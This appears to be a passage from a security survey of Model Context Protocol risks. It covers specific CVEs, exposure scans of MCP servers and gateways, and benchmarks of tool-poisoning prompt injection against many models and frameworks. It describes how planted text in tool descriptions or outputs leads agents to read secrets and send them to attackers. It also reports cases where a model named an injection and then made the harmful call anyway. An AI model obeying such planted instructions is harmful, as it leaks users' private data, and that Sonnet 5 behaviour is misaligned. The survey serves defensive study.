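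JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) shows that the proxy did not adequately check the address a server gave it to open in the user's browser. On Windows, the proxy passed the address through a command interpreter, so a hostile server could run any command on the user's machine. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had little control over their parameters. The attack required the user to connect to a hostile server, or to a legitimate one over an unencrypted connection while an attacker was on the same network. JFrog thinks the unencrypted case is likely inside companies, because people tend to trust servers on their own network.

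MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers, consists of a web page and a proxy that runs on the developer's machine. The proxy can start programs because it needs to launch local servers, but it did not check who sent a request. Lumelsky (2025) showed in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* that a public website could send the proxy a command through the developer's browser, using a 19-year-old weakness in how browsers treat one special network address. The developer only had to visit the page while the Inspector was running. Some copies of the Inspector were also directly reachable from the internet.

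The flaw scores 9.4 in OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), and GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) credits Rémy Marot of the security company Tenable with finding it. After Anthropic's fix, the proxy can still start programs, but it requires a secret token for each session and refuses requests from unfamiliar websites.

### Smithery and its hosted servers

Smithery runs a catalogue of MCP servers and hosts servers so that people don't have to run them themselves. Contributors submit their code with a configuration file that names the folder to build from. In June 2025 GitGuardian found that Smithery accepted folders outside the contributor's own code, including the home directory of the account that ran the build.

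That directory contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud company whose machines ran the hosted servers. Smithery's build process used the token to reach the store of packaged servers. Fly.io uses the same type of token for this store and for controlling machines, and Smithery's token had permission for both. It gave access to 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers, and let its holder run commands on them.

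GitGuardian's researchers recorded the traffic reaching one server and found a client's API key in a request. The same method would have worked on the other servers, and the researchers estimate that it could have exposed the secrets of thousands of customers. They found no evidence that anyone had used it. Smithery replaced the token and partly fixed the flaw the day after GitGuardian's report, and fully fixed it a day later.

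Smithery's unchecked path is the same class of error as the Git server's, but the Git server's flaw endangered one user's machine at a time. At Smithery, the file-reading bug exposed an over-privileged token that gave an attacker control of everyone's servers. Storing customers' keys in a vault would not have protected them if the servers still received the keys in requests, because the attacker could read them as they arrived. GitGuardian adds that most MCP servers use long-lived API keys to reach outside services.

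| Flaw | Where | Access needed | Consequence | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143, 68144 and 68145 | mcp-server-git | Text the agent reads | Reading and overwriting files; code execution with a file-writing tool | Update to 2025.12.18 |
| GHSA-8g7g-hmwm-6rv2 | n8n-mcp | Authenticated caller | Use of the n8n key beyond the permitted tools | 2.50.1 |
| CVE-2025-6514 | mcp-remote | User connects to a hostile or intercepted server | Commands on the user's machine | 0.1.16 |
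| CVE-2025-49596 | MCP Inspector | Developer visits a hostile page, or the proxy is exposed | Commands on the developer's machine | 0.14.1 |
| Smithery path traversal | Hosting service | Ability to submit a server | Control of thousands of hosted servers | Host repaired it, 15 June 2025 |

### The dispute over starting local servers

MCP normally uses STDIO for local servers. The client starts the server as a program on its own machine, and the two exchange messages through the program's standard input and output. The configuration therefore has to contain a command to start the server. Cantina examined MCP's official Python software development kit (SDK), which developers build on, and found that it passes this command directly to the function that starts a process.

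The official MCP SDKs run whatever command they receive and report an error afterwards if no MCP server responds. This is harmless when the developer wrote the command, but many applications let their users supply it. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this behavior a "critical, systemic vulnerability" affecting the official SDKs in every language.

OX ran commands on six live services with this flaw. Letta, a platform for building agents, offered users only remote connections in its interface, but its production servers also accepted and executed a STDIO configuration. Langflow accepted STDIO configurations even from visitors without an account. OX listed ten products, three of which had patches when it published.

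OX Security asked Anthropic either to let developers define a list of permitted commands in advance or to require an explicit "unsafe" flag before the SDK would run anything else. Anthropic declined and, according to OX, called the behaviour "expected", described the STDIO model as a secure default, and said developers were responsible for checking input.

The Model Context Protocol's security policy explains a similar position. The client starts the server, and both may run with "equivalent environment-level privilege", so the project does not treat attacks by one on the other as vulnerabilities. This reasoning answers complaints about hostile local servers well, but it does not fully address OX's case, in which a stranger on the internet chooses a command to run on someone else's machine.

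Anthropic, then, holds application developers responsible for deciding who may supply a command and for validating it. OX argues that the SDK should do this by default because the present design, it told SecurityWeek, "places the entire burden of security on the downstream developer".

Anthropic seems right that the bug is in the applications that use the SDK. The function is meant to start programs, and an application that passes it text from strangers would be unsafe with almost any such function. OX's figure of 150 million downloads is therefore a poor guide to how many systems are vulnerable, since a downloaded SDK is dangerous in this way only if untrusted input can reach the command. But so many teams made the same mistake that the default looks poor, and a flag in the code would have taken little effort and been easy for reviewers to spot.

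A list of permitted commands is hard to get right. Flowise, another tool for building agents, already had such a list and also filtered special characters, but OX bypassed both by using an option of a permitted command. A list in the SDK could fail in the same way if it checked program names but not their options, although OX presents the bypass as proof that individual applications can't protect themselves.

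Neither party's rule works well for Windsurf, an AI coding tool whose agent could edit its own list of MCP servers. OX showed that planted text could make the agent add an entry to the list, and Windsurf then ran the command in that entry with no further action by the user. The command came from a trusted file on the user's machine. Windsurf could prevent this by stopping the agent from editing that file, or by asking the user before starting any new server.

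Anthropic is also no longer the only party that can resolve this issue, because it donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in late 2025, though its staff are still among the maintainers. MCP's November 2026 roadmap proposes carrying web-style messages over STDIO so that local and remote servers work alike. The client would still run a command to start the local server, so that command would still need checking.

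### What the authorization specification requires

The first version of MCP had no comprehensive framework for authorization. Model Context Protocol (2025) added one in March 2025, based on the OAuth 2.1 standard. Authorization is still optional, so a remote server that lets anyone call its tools without logging in complies with the protocol. The rules in the table apply to remote servers that use authorization.

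| Point | Status in the version of 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Server publishes where clients can get a token | Required |
| Client states which server the token is for | Required |
| Client sends the token with every request, and never in the web address | Required |
| Client asks only for the scopes it needs | Recommended |
| Authorization server identifies itself when a login completes | Recommended |
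| Client checks that identity if it is present | Required, new in this version |
| Client keeps its credentials separate for each authorization server | Required, newly spelled out |

Most of the required items are older than the July version. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the identity check as new. A client may deal with several authorization servers, and a malicious one could trick it into handing over a login code issued by a legitimate one. This resembles the mix-up between apps that Luo, Wang and colleagues found on integration platforms. The client now records which server it expects a response from and compares this with the name the server gives before sending the code anywhere. If the server neither gives its name nor announces that it will, the client may proceed without the check. According to the specification, a later version is expected to make the name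 compulsory.

The July version also discourages dynamic registration, in which a client registers with an authorization server automatically. The preferred method is for the client to publish a description of itself at a web address, where the authorization server fetches it. The old method will keep working for now but will be removed in a future version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Another change requires each remote request to state the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow or block the call without reading the message itself. The server must confirm that this name matches the one in the message. Otherwise, a gateway could approve one tool while the server ran another.

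Following these rules fully would not have prevented any of the flaws in the earlier table. The Git server runs locally, so the rules do not apply to it. The Smithery flaw was in the host's build process. In mcp-remote, the dangerous address arrived as part of the login procedure, so requiring a login gave a hostile server another way to attack.

The roadmap also acknowledges that MCP authorization assumes a person with a browser is there to approve access, while agents increasingly act for absent users or start other agents that should have less authority. The next version of MCP, due on 30 March 2027, may address some of this. The maintainers also plan to finish DPoP, a method that ties a token to a cryptographic key held by the client, so that a copied token is useless without the key.

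### Weaknesses that patches leave in place

If models never followed planted instructions, tool poisoning would disappear. The Git server's missing checks would still be bugs, but a stranger could no longer reach them by planting text. The flaws in mcp-remote, MCP Inspector and Smithery would remain, because attackers can exploit them without fooling a model.

The problem has not disappeared with current models, and a patched server can still be used in an attack. The repaired Git server rejects any path outside its repository, but it will still return a confidential file from inside the repository. A misled agent can then paste the contents into a message through another tool. Both calls are valid, so the attack requires no bug in either server.

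In a March post on tool labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has planted. It uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. MCP users often combine all three from different servers in one session, so a company could approve each server in a separate review and still end up with a dangerous combination.

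An MCP server can label a tool as read-only, and a client might then skip the confirmation step. But the server's author writes the label, so a hostile server can apply it to a tool that deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The resulting specification defines the labels as hints that clients must not trust unless they trust the server.

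Accurate labels could still help the client, which doesn't have to rely on the model's judgement. Once an agent has read outside content, the client could treat the whole session as tainted and ask a person to approve any call that might send data out. In March the maintainers were considering five proposals for richer labels, but they think even good labels can't replace network controls or a sandbox when someone needs a guarantee. They also note that many developers of autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as friction and prefer sandboxing.

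## Internet scans and registry studies

Some researchers look for flawed middle-layer software by scanning the internet for servers that respond to anyone. Others download the code of published MCP servers and search it for signs of vulnerabilities. Their headline figures range from under 8% to over 90%, mostly because they measured different things.

### Exposed workflow platforms

Censys, a company that continuously scans the public internet, found that exposed AI infrastructure grew 63% in nine months (Censys, 2026). *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the totals as 164,088 IP addresses in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, across 44 products. One company can have many addresses, so these totals don't show how many companies are exposed.

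About half of the growth seems to come from OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. It had no control panel until 5 January 2026. Censys saw two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by 7 April. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) cites a Censys report that counted more than 54,000, out of a total increase of about 104,000 addresses. Either many owners took their panels offline after April or Censys changed how it counted them.

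The growth rate seems more reliable than the total. In a preview of the same report, Censys (2026) counted over 294,000 addresses for 43 products, about 26,000 more than in the final version, but the growth it found was also just over 60%. Langflow, which attackers targeted in August, grew 169%.

n8n was the most exposed product, with 113,926 servers. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*, explains how Censys estimated how many of them had serious flaws. It could read the software version on 89% of the servers, or about 101,000. It then checked each version against the flaws scored 9.0 or higher that became public between December 2025 and May 2026. At least one of them affected 76% of the readable versions, which comes to about 77,000 servers (Censys's exact figure is 76,991). The other 12,500 or so servers may be better or worse.

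The 77,000 figure is closer to a count of servers that a user with permission to edit workflows could take over than of servers that a stranger could, because nearly all the main n8n flaws require an account. That is still bad for a platform that many employees share. Ni8mare and the February form flaw don't require an account, but both depend on the server having a suitable web form. When Censys recalculated the share without flaws that depend on particular settings, it hardly moved, to 75.9%. That recalculation probably removes the flaws a stranger could use and keeps the ones that need a login, so the small change doesn't show that settings make little difference.

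The figure also depends on which flaws Censys included. The median server was 103 releases behind the latest version, but n8n publishes releases almost daily, so it was only about four months out of date. At least half of the servers with a readable version therefore probably had the December fix for CVE-2025-68613, the flaw that CISA listed as exploited in March. However, the count leaves out the two sandbox escapes that n8n disclosed on 22 July. If Censys had included those and scanned that day, the share would have been close to 100%.

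TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue* reports that Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet, found almost 60,000 n8n servers still exposed to the Ni8mare flaw. Not all of them will have the kind of form that Ni8mare requires, so this is an upper limit on the number that can be exploited through it.

Censys also found that 67% of the n8n servers exposed the platform's own port with no proxy in front. A proxy can require a second login or block unfamiliar addresses, and these protections would still work if someone found another flaw in n8n's own login.

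### Gateways that accepted the example key

Trying a key on a server gives firmer evidence than reading its version number. The setup guide for LiteLLM, an open-source gateway for calls to model providers, contains an example administrator key and a comment that operators should replace it before any real use. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026), the cloud security company Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways in February 2026 through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Of these, 294 (9.6%) accepted the example key.

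Of the 294 operators, 191 had set no key, so their gateways would have accepted any request. The other 103 had left the example key in place. Before version 1.82.0-stable, a LiteLLM gateway started without a key gave every request full administrator rights. Setting a long random key solves both problems and doesn't require an upgrade.

An administrator can read the key for every model provider the gateway uses, see the prompts and replies that pass through it, and reach internal tools connected through MCP. In tests, Wiz also used administrator access to get the cloud credentials of the machine running the gateway, though nobody has reported an attacker doing this to a real company. Under LiteLLM's security policy, attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as a missing key, are not vulnerabilities.

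The missing keys also mean that other severity scores can understate the risk. LiteLLM rates CVE-2026-59821, a code execution flaw in versions before 1.82.0-stable, at only 2.1 because the attacker needs a highly privileged account. On an affected gateway that accepts the example key from the setup guide, anyone who has read the guide has that level of access.

In February, Wiz tested 3,074 gateways and found 9.6% of them open. Its second scan, in August, found more than 85,000 LiteLLM instances, but the company thinks most are decoys or test systems. Censys's data supports this, since its count of exposed LiteLLM servers only about doubled in the nine months to July. Applying the February rate to the August total would give about 8,000 open gateways, but most of those may not be real. The 9.6% is sound for the gateways Wiz tested, but there is no current figure.

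### Live MCP servers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used Shodan and a similar search engine to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one the message that opens an MCP session, and 7,973 answered correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand, and 99 were MCP servers. Nearly three quarters of the candidates did not answer correctly, so a count taken straight from a search engine can be far too high.

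Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used a fixed token or API key. The researchers looked at a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one company had built a server for internal use and forgotten to add a login, so anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

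Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. Many of the flaws could lead to account takeover. The most common kind, found in 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic registration (the automatic sign-up of clients), which MCP's July specification now discourages. The 119 servers are only 5% of the OAuth servers in the study. The researchers tested only servers that supported dynamic registration and left out 316 that they couldn't test because of strict company access controls, so the sample probably excludes many of the best-protected servers.

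Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, also called the servers' tools. Over four runs in July 2026, Padilla gathered candidates from eleven sources, confirmed 640 MCP servers and tested 414 of them with purpose-built software. After manual checks, Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to the maintainers, 19 of which are now public. One was in a document search tool that passed users' text unchecked into a database query. One server can have several vulnerabilities, so 68 divided by 414 is not the share of servers that are vulnerable.

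The study's best-known figure is that 91.8% of the tested servers (380 of 414) lacked OAuth. Padilla sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, which overstates the result, because a server without OAuth may still require an API key. Only one run counted servers whose tools needed no credential, and it found 106 out of 464, or 23%. Some of the fixed tokens Padilla found were empty or easy to guess, so the share with no effective protection was probably higher.

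The selection of servers also raised the 91.8% figure. Padilla confirmed a server only if it completed the opening exchange with an anonymous caller, and did not test servers that returned an authentication error. This excluded any server that required an OAuth login from the first message.

A server that provides public data, such as weather forecasts or published documentation, may not need OAuth. It has no user accounts and no private data, so a login would protect very little. The lack of a login becomes serious when the server's tools can read private records, make changes or spend money.

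Even a public server has to check its input. One server in Padilla's study had a tool that fetched any web address a caller gave it, a flaw called server-side request forgery. The tool apparently tried to contact an internal cloud address that can issue credentials for the machine. Padilla inferred this because the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3, but retrieved no credentials, so the test does not prove that an attacker would have got them. The maintainer fixed the flaw by restricting the tool to approved sites. Adding OAuth would have reduced the number of people who could exploit the flaw without fixing it.

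Padilla also reports 687 tools that run system commands without requiring a credential. If that is right, a stranger could use any of them to take control of a machine, unless the tool runs in a sandbox. The number needs an independent check because Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* had already listed 687 "System Control" services in April, among 12,520 MCP services. The match may be a coincidence, since the two studies counted different things in different samples.

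Many MCP servers are also short-lived. Of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) had disappeared three days later. Only 9 of the 41 most dangerous servers (22.0%) had disappeared, so these seem to last longer than average.

Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* found MCP in 80% of companies' cloud environments. About one in six of those, or about 13% of all the environments, exposed at least one server to the internet. Around 70% of the exposed servers gave their full list of tools to an anonymous caller, but only about 42% returned real data. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports that all 119 servers checked by hand in an earlier scan listed their tools to anyone, but this doesn't show that anyone could run those tools, because a server can publish its list and still require a credential to run anything.

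Wiz's 42% is close to the 40.55% of servers that Zhou and colleagues found had no authentication, but the servers Wiz found sound more worrying. Some belonged to Fortune 500 companies and exposed employees' personal data or let callers delete records in live systems. So the finding that most open servers are harmless demonstrations may not hold inside large companies.

### Code and silent changes in the public registry

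Internet scans can't find MCP servers that run only on somebody's laptop, but researchers can examine the code that people download to run there. The official MCP registry lets anyone publish a server under a name that clients can look up. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 entries in August 2026 and obtained source code for 14,353 of them. Kraishan then used a scanner to search the code for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness, but did not run any of the servers.

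The scanner reported at least one high-severity finding in 11.14% of the servers. Kraishan checked 294 findings of all severities by hand and judged 165 (56%) to be real. Correcting for the error rate of each type of finding lowers the high-severity share to about 7.6%. Most of what remains is unauthenticated exposure, such as code that accepts connections from any network or turns authentication off. The same correction lowers the rate of command injection, in which a caller's text runs as a system command, from 1.06% to 0.18%, because only 7 of the 42 such findings Kraishan checked were real.

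A project's number of GitHub stars did not correlate with its number of security findings, although the most popular tenth of servers did better than the rest.

Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. About 41% had undergone what Kraishan calls a silent change, in which the server's description or destination changed but its identifiers stayed the same. Most of these changes are probably harmless, since even a reworded description counts.

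The more serious cases are the 370 servers (4.2% of the 8,900) whose remote endpoint, the address that receives a client's calls, moved to a different host while the registry name stayed the same. The share must be higher among servers that have a remote endpoint, because only 36% of the version records list one. A client that follows the registry entry would send its requests, and any credentials in them, to the new host, and MCP has no mechanism for telling the user. Kraishan expects that most of the moves were routine, such as a change of hosting company, but someone who had taken over a maintainer's account could leave the same record. Kraishan suggests that clients remember the host the user first approved and ask again if it changes.

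The registry does not store tool definitions, so a maintainer can rewrite the descriptions that models read, which is where tool poisoning happens, without leaving a trace in the registry.

Kraishan found that servers with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. Odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without one. If, hypothetically, 10% of the servers without silent changes had a high-severity finding, their odds would be 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 2.96 gives odds of 0.33, which corresponds to a share of about 25%, or two and a half times the original 10%. The ratio covers every kind of silent change, so it doesn't measure the odds for the 370 moved endpoints in particular.

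The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.56 to 3.42, so the link is unlikely to be due to chance. But it doesn't show that silent changes cause weaknesses, and rewording a description can't put a bug into the code. Kraishan attributes both to careless development. Project size may also matter, since more code gives the scanner more chances to raise an alarm, true or false, and larger projects may publish more versions in which a silent change can occur. The 2.96 figure does not adjust for size or age. A silent change may therefore be a good reason to inspect a server more closely, but preventing such changes would not make its code safer.

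### Why the percentages differ

Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used AI to look for vulnerabilities in more than 19,000 repositories of MCP server code. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable. The company estimates from this that between 600 and 1,650 of the repositories contain an exploitable flaw. The table lists this study alongside the others.

| Study | What it examined | Method | Main figure | What it misses |
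|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, on Censys | About 101,000 n8n servers with a readable version | Version compared with advisories | 76% had a critical flaw | Who can log in, and which settings are on |
| The Hacker News, on Wiz | 3,074 LiteLLM gateways | Trying the example key | 9.6% accepted it | Anything since February |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live MCP servers | Opening a session | 40.55% had no authentication | How sensitive most of the data was |
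| Padilla | 414 MCP servers that answered strangers | Live tests of tools | 91.8% lacked OAuth | Servers that turn strangers away |
| Wiz | Exposed MCP servers in cloud environments | Live tests of tools | About 42% returned real data | Servers outside those environments |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 registered servers | Pattern matching | 11.1% had a high-severity finding, 7.6% after correction | Whether anyone runs the code, and how |
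| Trend Micro | Over 19,000 code repositories | AI review with further checks | 3.1% to 8.6% exploitable | Whether anyone runs the code, and how |

Much of the spread in results comes from which servers each study sampled. Padilla's sample consists of servers that respond to unknown clients, whereas many servers in Kraishan's are never put online. Registry studies also count each entry once, however many users it has, while internet scans count every copy they can reach. None of the studies covers servers on private company networks, which may hold the most valuable credentials.

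Code analysis and live testing also go wrong in different ways. Code analysis can flag code that is safe in use, because the operator has put a login in front of it or because no caller's input can reach the faulty line. Live testing catches server setup mistakes that aren't in the published code, but researchers who want to stay within the law have to stop before doing any damage, so they often have to infer a flaw from a delay or an unusually long reply.

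The studies disagree most about tool poisoning, because they count different things as findings. Kraishan found no cases among 14,353 servers, while Padilla lists 47 affected servers out of 414. Kraishan's scanner looked for hidden instructions in tool descriptions, but it could extract descriptions from only 4,238 repositories, so the result covers fewer than 14,353 servers. Padilla's category also includes servers that repeated a planted test definition in a reply, or whose tools changed during a session without the notice that MCP provides for. A non-malicious server with careless code could do either. Kraishan's result is better evidence of how often people publish openly poisoned tools, which seems to be very rare, but pattern matching would miss instructions that an attacker had carefully disguised.

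## Experiments on steering agents through their tools

Openly poisoned tools seem to be rare in the public registry, but an agent only has to connect to one to be exposed. To test what happens next, researchers give agents an ordinary task and a tool that contains planted instructions, then record what the agents do. AgentDojo, a test environment from 2024, is an early example. Published attack success rates range from 0% to 100%. Models differ a great deal, as do the attacks researchers choose and what they count as a success.

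### How a tool's text reaches the model

When an agent connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, a plain-language description, and notes on the inputs the tool accepts. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) traced this text through the code of eleven frameworks, which are libraries for building agents. All eleven copied it word for word into the model's context, the input the model uses to choose its next step. Frameworks add the output of each tool call to the context in the same way.

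*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's context into four parts: the developer's fixed instructions, the user's task, the descriptions of the available tools, and everything the tools have returned so far. The model reads all four as one sequence and uses them to choose its next action, even though they come from different people, only some of whom have the right to give the agent orders.

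Model providers label the parts of a conversation, for example as "system", "user" or "tool". Training teaches models to give some labels more weight, but no software enforces this. The labels also show how text arrived, which is different from who wrote it. In the shop's workflow, the platform pastes the customer's email into the prompt, so a stranger's words reach the model in the same message as the shop's instructions. The order record may also contain a delivery note the customer typed. MCP has no field that marks whether a sentence in a description is information or an instruction, so the model has to judge from the wording.

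Where planted instructions appear also affects whether they work. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) moved instructions that an earlier benchmark had planted in tool output into tool descriptions, where almost none of them worked. The researchers think this is because tool output is the newest text in the context, whereas a description is one of many background entries. A model that resists planted instructions in one place may therefore still follow them in the other.

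### Seven clients and four attacks

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, compared seven applications in which people run agents. In November 2025 they connected each application to a malicious server and made harmless requests, such as adding two numbers. They tested four attacks, meant to make the agent read private files, log the user's activity, display a disguised link, or download and run a script. The researchers do not mention repeating any of the 28 combinations of application and attack. They rated a result unsafe if the attack went through undetected, partial if it ran with warnings or limits, and safe if something prevented it.

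| Client | Model | Unsafe | Partial | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Several, on the default setting | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 3 |

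Huang and colleagues summarise this as a success rate ranging from 0% in Claude Desktop to 100% in Cursor. The Cursor figure is based on four trials. The Claude Desktop figure excludes partial results, and five of the seven clients, including Claude Desktop, scored 0% when counted that way.

The researchers also conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but the experiment can't show this. Cursor produced four of the five unsafe results while running on its default selection of models, so nobody can tell how another client would have done with the same models. Many of the safe results seem to be due to the model. Huang and colleagues themselves credit refusals by the model for stopping the file attack in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue, and for stopping the script in all four clients that blocked it. Five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions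 at all, and the other two checked them only partly.

Client design determined some results. Claude Code and Gemini CLI run in a text terminal, where the attack could not produce a disguised link. Continue displayed the disguised link but showed its real address when the user hovered over it. Claude Code did worse on the file attack than Claude Desktop and Continue, although all three used Claude Sonnet 4.5. This could reflect a real difference between the clients or chance. The two unsafe results for the script attack are weaker evidence than they look, because Cursor and Cline ran the script when someone explicitly told them to.

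### Benchmarks across many models

Wang and colleagues built MCPTox from 353 real tools on 45 live servers. They wrote 1,348 test cases, each of which put a poisoned tool next to a server's genuine ones, and ran them on 20 model configurations. An attack counted as successful if the model generated a request to use a genuine tool for the attacker's purpose. On average, 36.5% of attacks succeeded, and the highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate of explicit refusals, at less than 3% of cases.

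The most successful attacks, which worked 46.7% of the time, left the user's request in place and changed one detail of it, such as the recipient of an email. In the shop, such an attack would send a refund the customer had asked for to the wrong account. The overall average probably understates how often the models were misled, because Wang and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the agent acted on the poisoned description but called the poisoned tool itself. This happened in 18.9% of the failed attacks.

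Unlike the client comparison, Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment tested the same 18 models in each of 12 set-ups (the eleven frameworks, plus OpenAI's programming interface with no framework). Each agent had a harmless task, a legitimate server, a malicious server, and a fake secret in its working folder. In July 2026, they ran 45 attack scenarios on every pairing of model and set-up, for a total of 9,720 combinations. An attack succeeded if the agent read the secret file, made a call that contained the secret or the researchers' address, or contacted the researchers' server. Excluding errors and skipped runs, 2,113 of 9,215 attacks (22.9%) succeeded. In a second full run, 93.5% of the combinations had the same outcome.

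Nine of the 12 set-ups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed because of side effects of their design. Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the scenarios. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks depended on. In smolagents (34.4%), tools appear to the model as program code. None of the frameworks checked for planted instructions. Rates for individual models could vary more across the nine similar set-ups, by up to 36.5 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick. Overall, though, rates differed far more between models than between set-ups, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

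COPEX, the benchmark by Birhan and colleagues, also holds the agent software fixed and changes only the model. It covers 25 types of attack in 125 scenarios, each run three times on nine models, for 3,375 trials. Its attack success rates are much higher, partly because it includes attacks on the client and the network that are invisible to the model. One of these, which redirects the connection to another server, succeeded against every model. Attacks through tools and servers succeeded 62.5% of the time on average, but this group also includes server behaviour that is invisible to the model.

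| Benchmark | Models | What counts as success | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 configurations | The model requests the harmful call | 36.5% | 5.1% to 72.8% |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | 18, in 12 set-ups | The agent reads the secret, makes the harmful call or contacts the researchers' server | 22.9% | 0.4% to 49.7% |
| Birhan and colleagues | 9 | Differs by attack, and sometimes a second model judges | 64.4% | 44.3% to 81.6% |

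Attack success rates for the same model can differ widely between benchmarks. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 12.4% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's test and 67.5% in COPEX. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's test and 70.9% in MCPTox. The 3.6% rate may partly reflect poor tool use, because a model that often gets its own tool calls wrong will also get the attacker's wrong, and Shaikh and Montaruli did not check how well the models did the same tasks without an attack. Rankings within one benchmark are therefore more useful than comparisons between benchmarks.

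The secret reached the researchers' server in 255 of Shaikh and Montaruli's 2,113 successes. This figure understates the attacks' effectiveness, because in about half of the successes the agent called a tool on the malicious server that only recorded the request. A real attacker would own that server and might already have the data.

Two of the teams also tested automatic screening. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner for tool descriptions, which caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Birhan and colleagues had a separate model screen the user's task and all the tool text, which cut the average success rate of a subset of eight attacks by 48.8%. Their screening checked each description only once, so it would miss a server that changed its description later. It also read a tool's output only after the tool had run, too late to prevent any damage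 on the server.

Framework developers mostly don't consider this their responsibility. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass on tool information exactly as it receives it. Microsoft pointed out that its documentation for AutoGen, another framework, describes MCP servers as trusted. Each position is defensible for a single library, and it isn't obvious that anyone should insist on a pattern scanner that misses more than half of the attacks. But as a result, the model was the only defence in nearly every set-up.

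### Results for current models

In 2025, better models were often easier to fool. Wang and colleagues found that turning on step-by-step reasoning in a small Qwen3 model raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%, and suggested that attackers benefited from the models' skill at following instructions. By July 2026 this no longer held for Anthropic's models. Shaikh and Montaruli measured attack success rates of 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 1.9% for Sonnet 5, 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 0.4% for Fable 5. The rate for Mistral's models rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for the newer Large 3, so a company can't assume that upgrading its model will make attacks less likely to succeed.

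Fable 5's 0.4% attack success rate comes from 2 successes in 465 attempts. Shaikh and Montaruli excluded as errors some other attempts that Anthropic's content filter stopped before the model replied. Counting all of those as successes would raise the rate to 13.5%, an unlikely worst case. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded only 10 times, but in 4 of those cases the model correctly identified the planted text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway, so a warning in an agent's output doesn't prove that the agent didn't make the call.

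Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, attacks on the model as a browser agent succeeded in 1 of 148 cases, compared with 80.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. With Anthropic's extra safeguards, which are software around the model, the rates were zero and 7.4%. The safeguards therefore removed most of the risk for the older model. The frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study included no such protection.

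Digital Applied (2026) quotes an attack success rate of 0.41% against coding agents using Fable 5, released in June 2026, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attackers in that test adapted their methods and had 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, had achieved the best result so far on an external prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, objects in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the model had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that a reassuring headline obscured this. Both accounts may be right, since Anthropic's own coding and computer-use tests put Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, more robust than one but less robust than the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September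 update, Mythos 5.1, describes it as the company's most robust model yet on the external benchmark.

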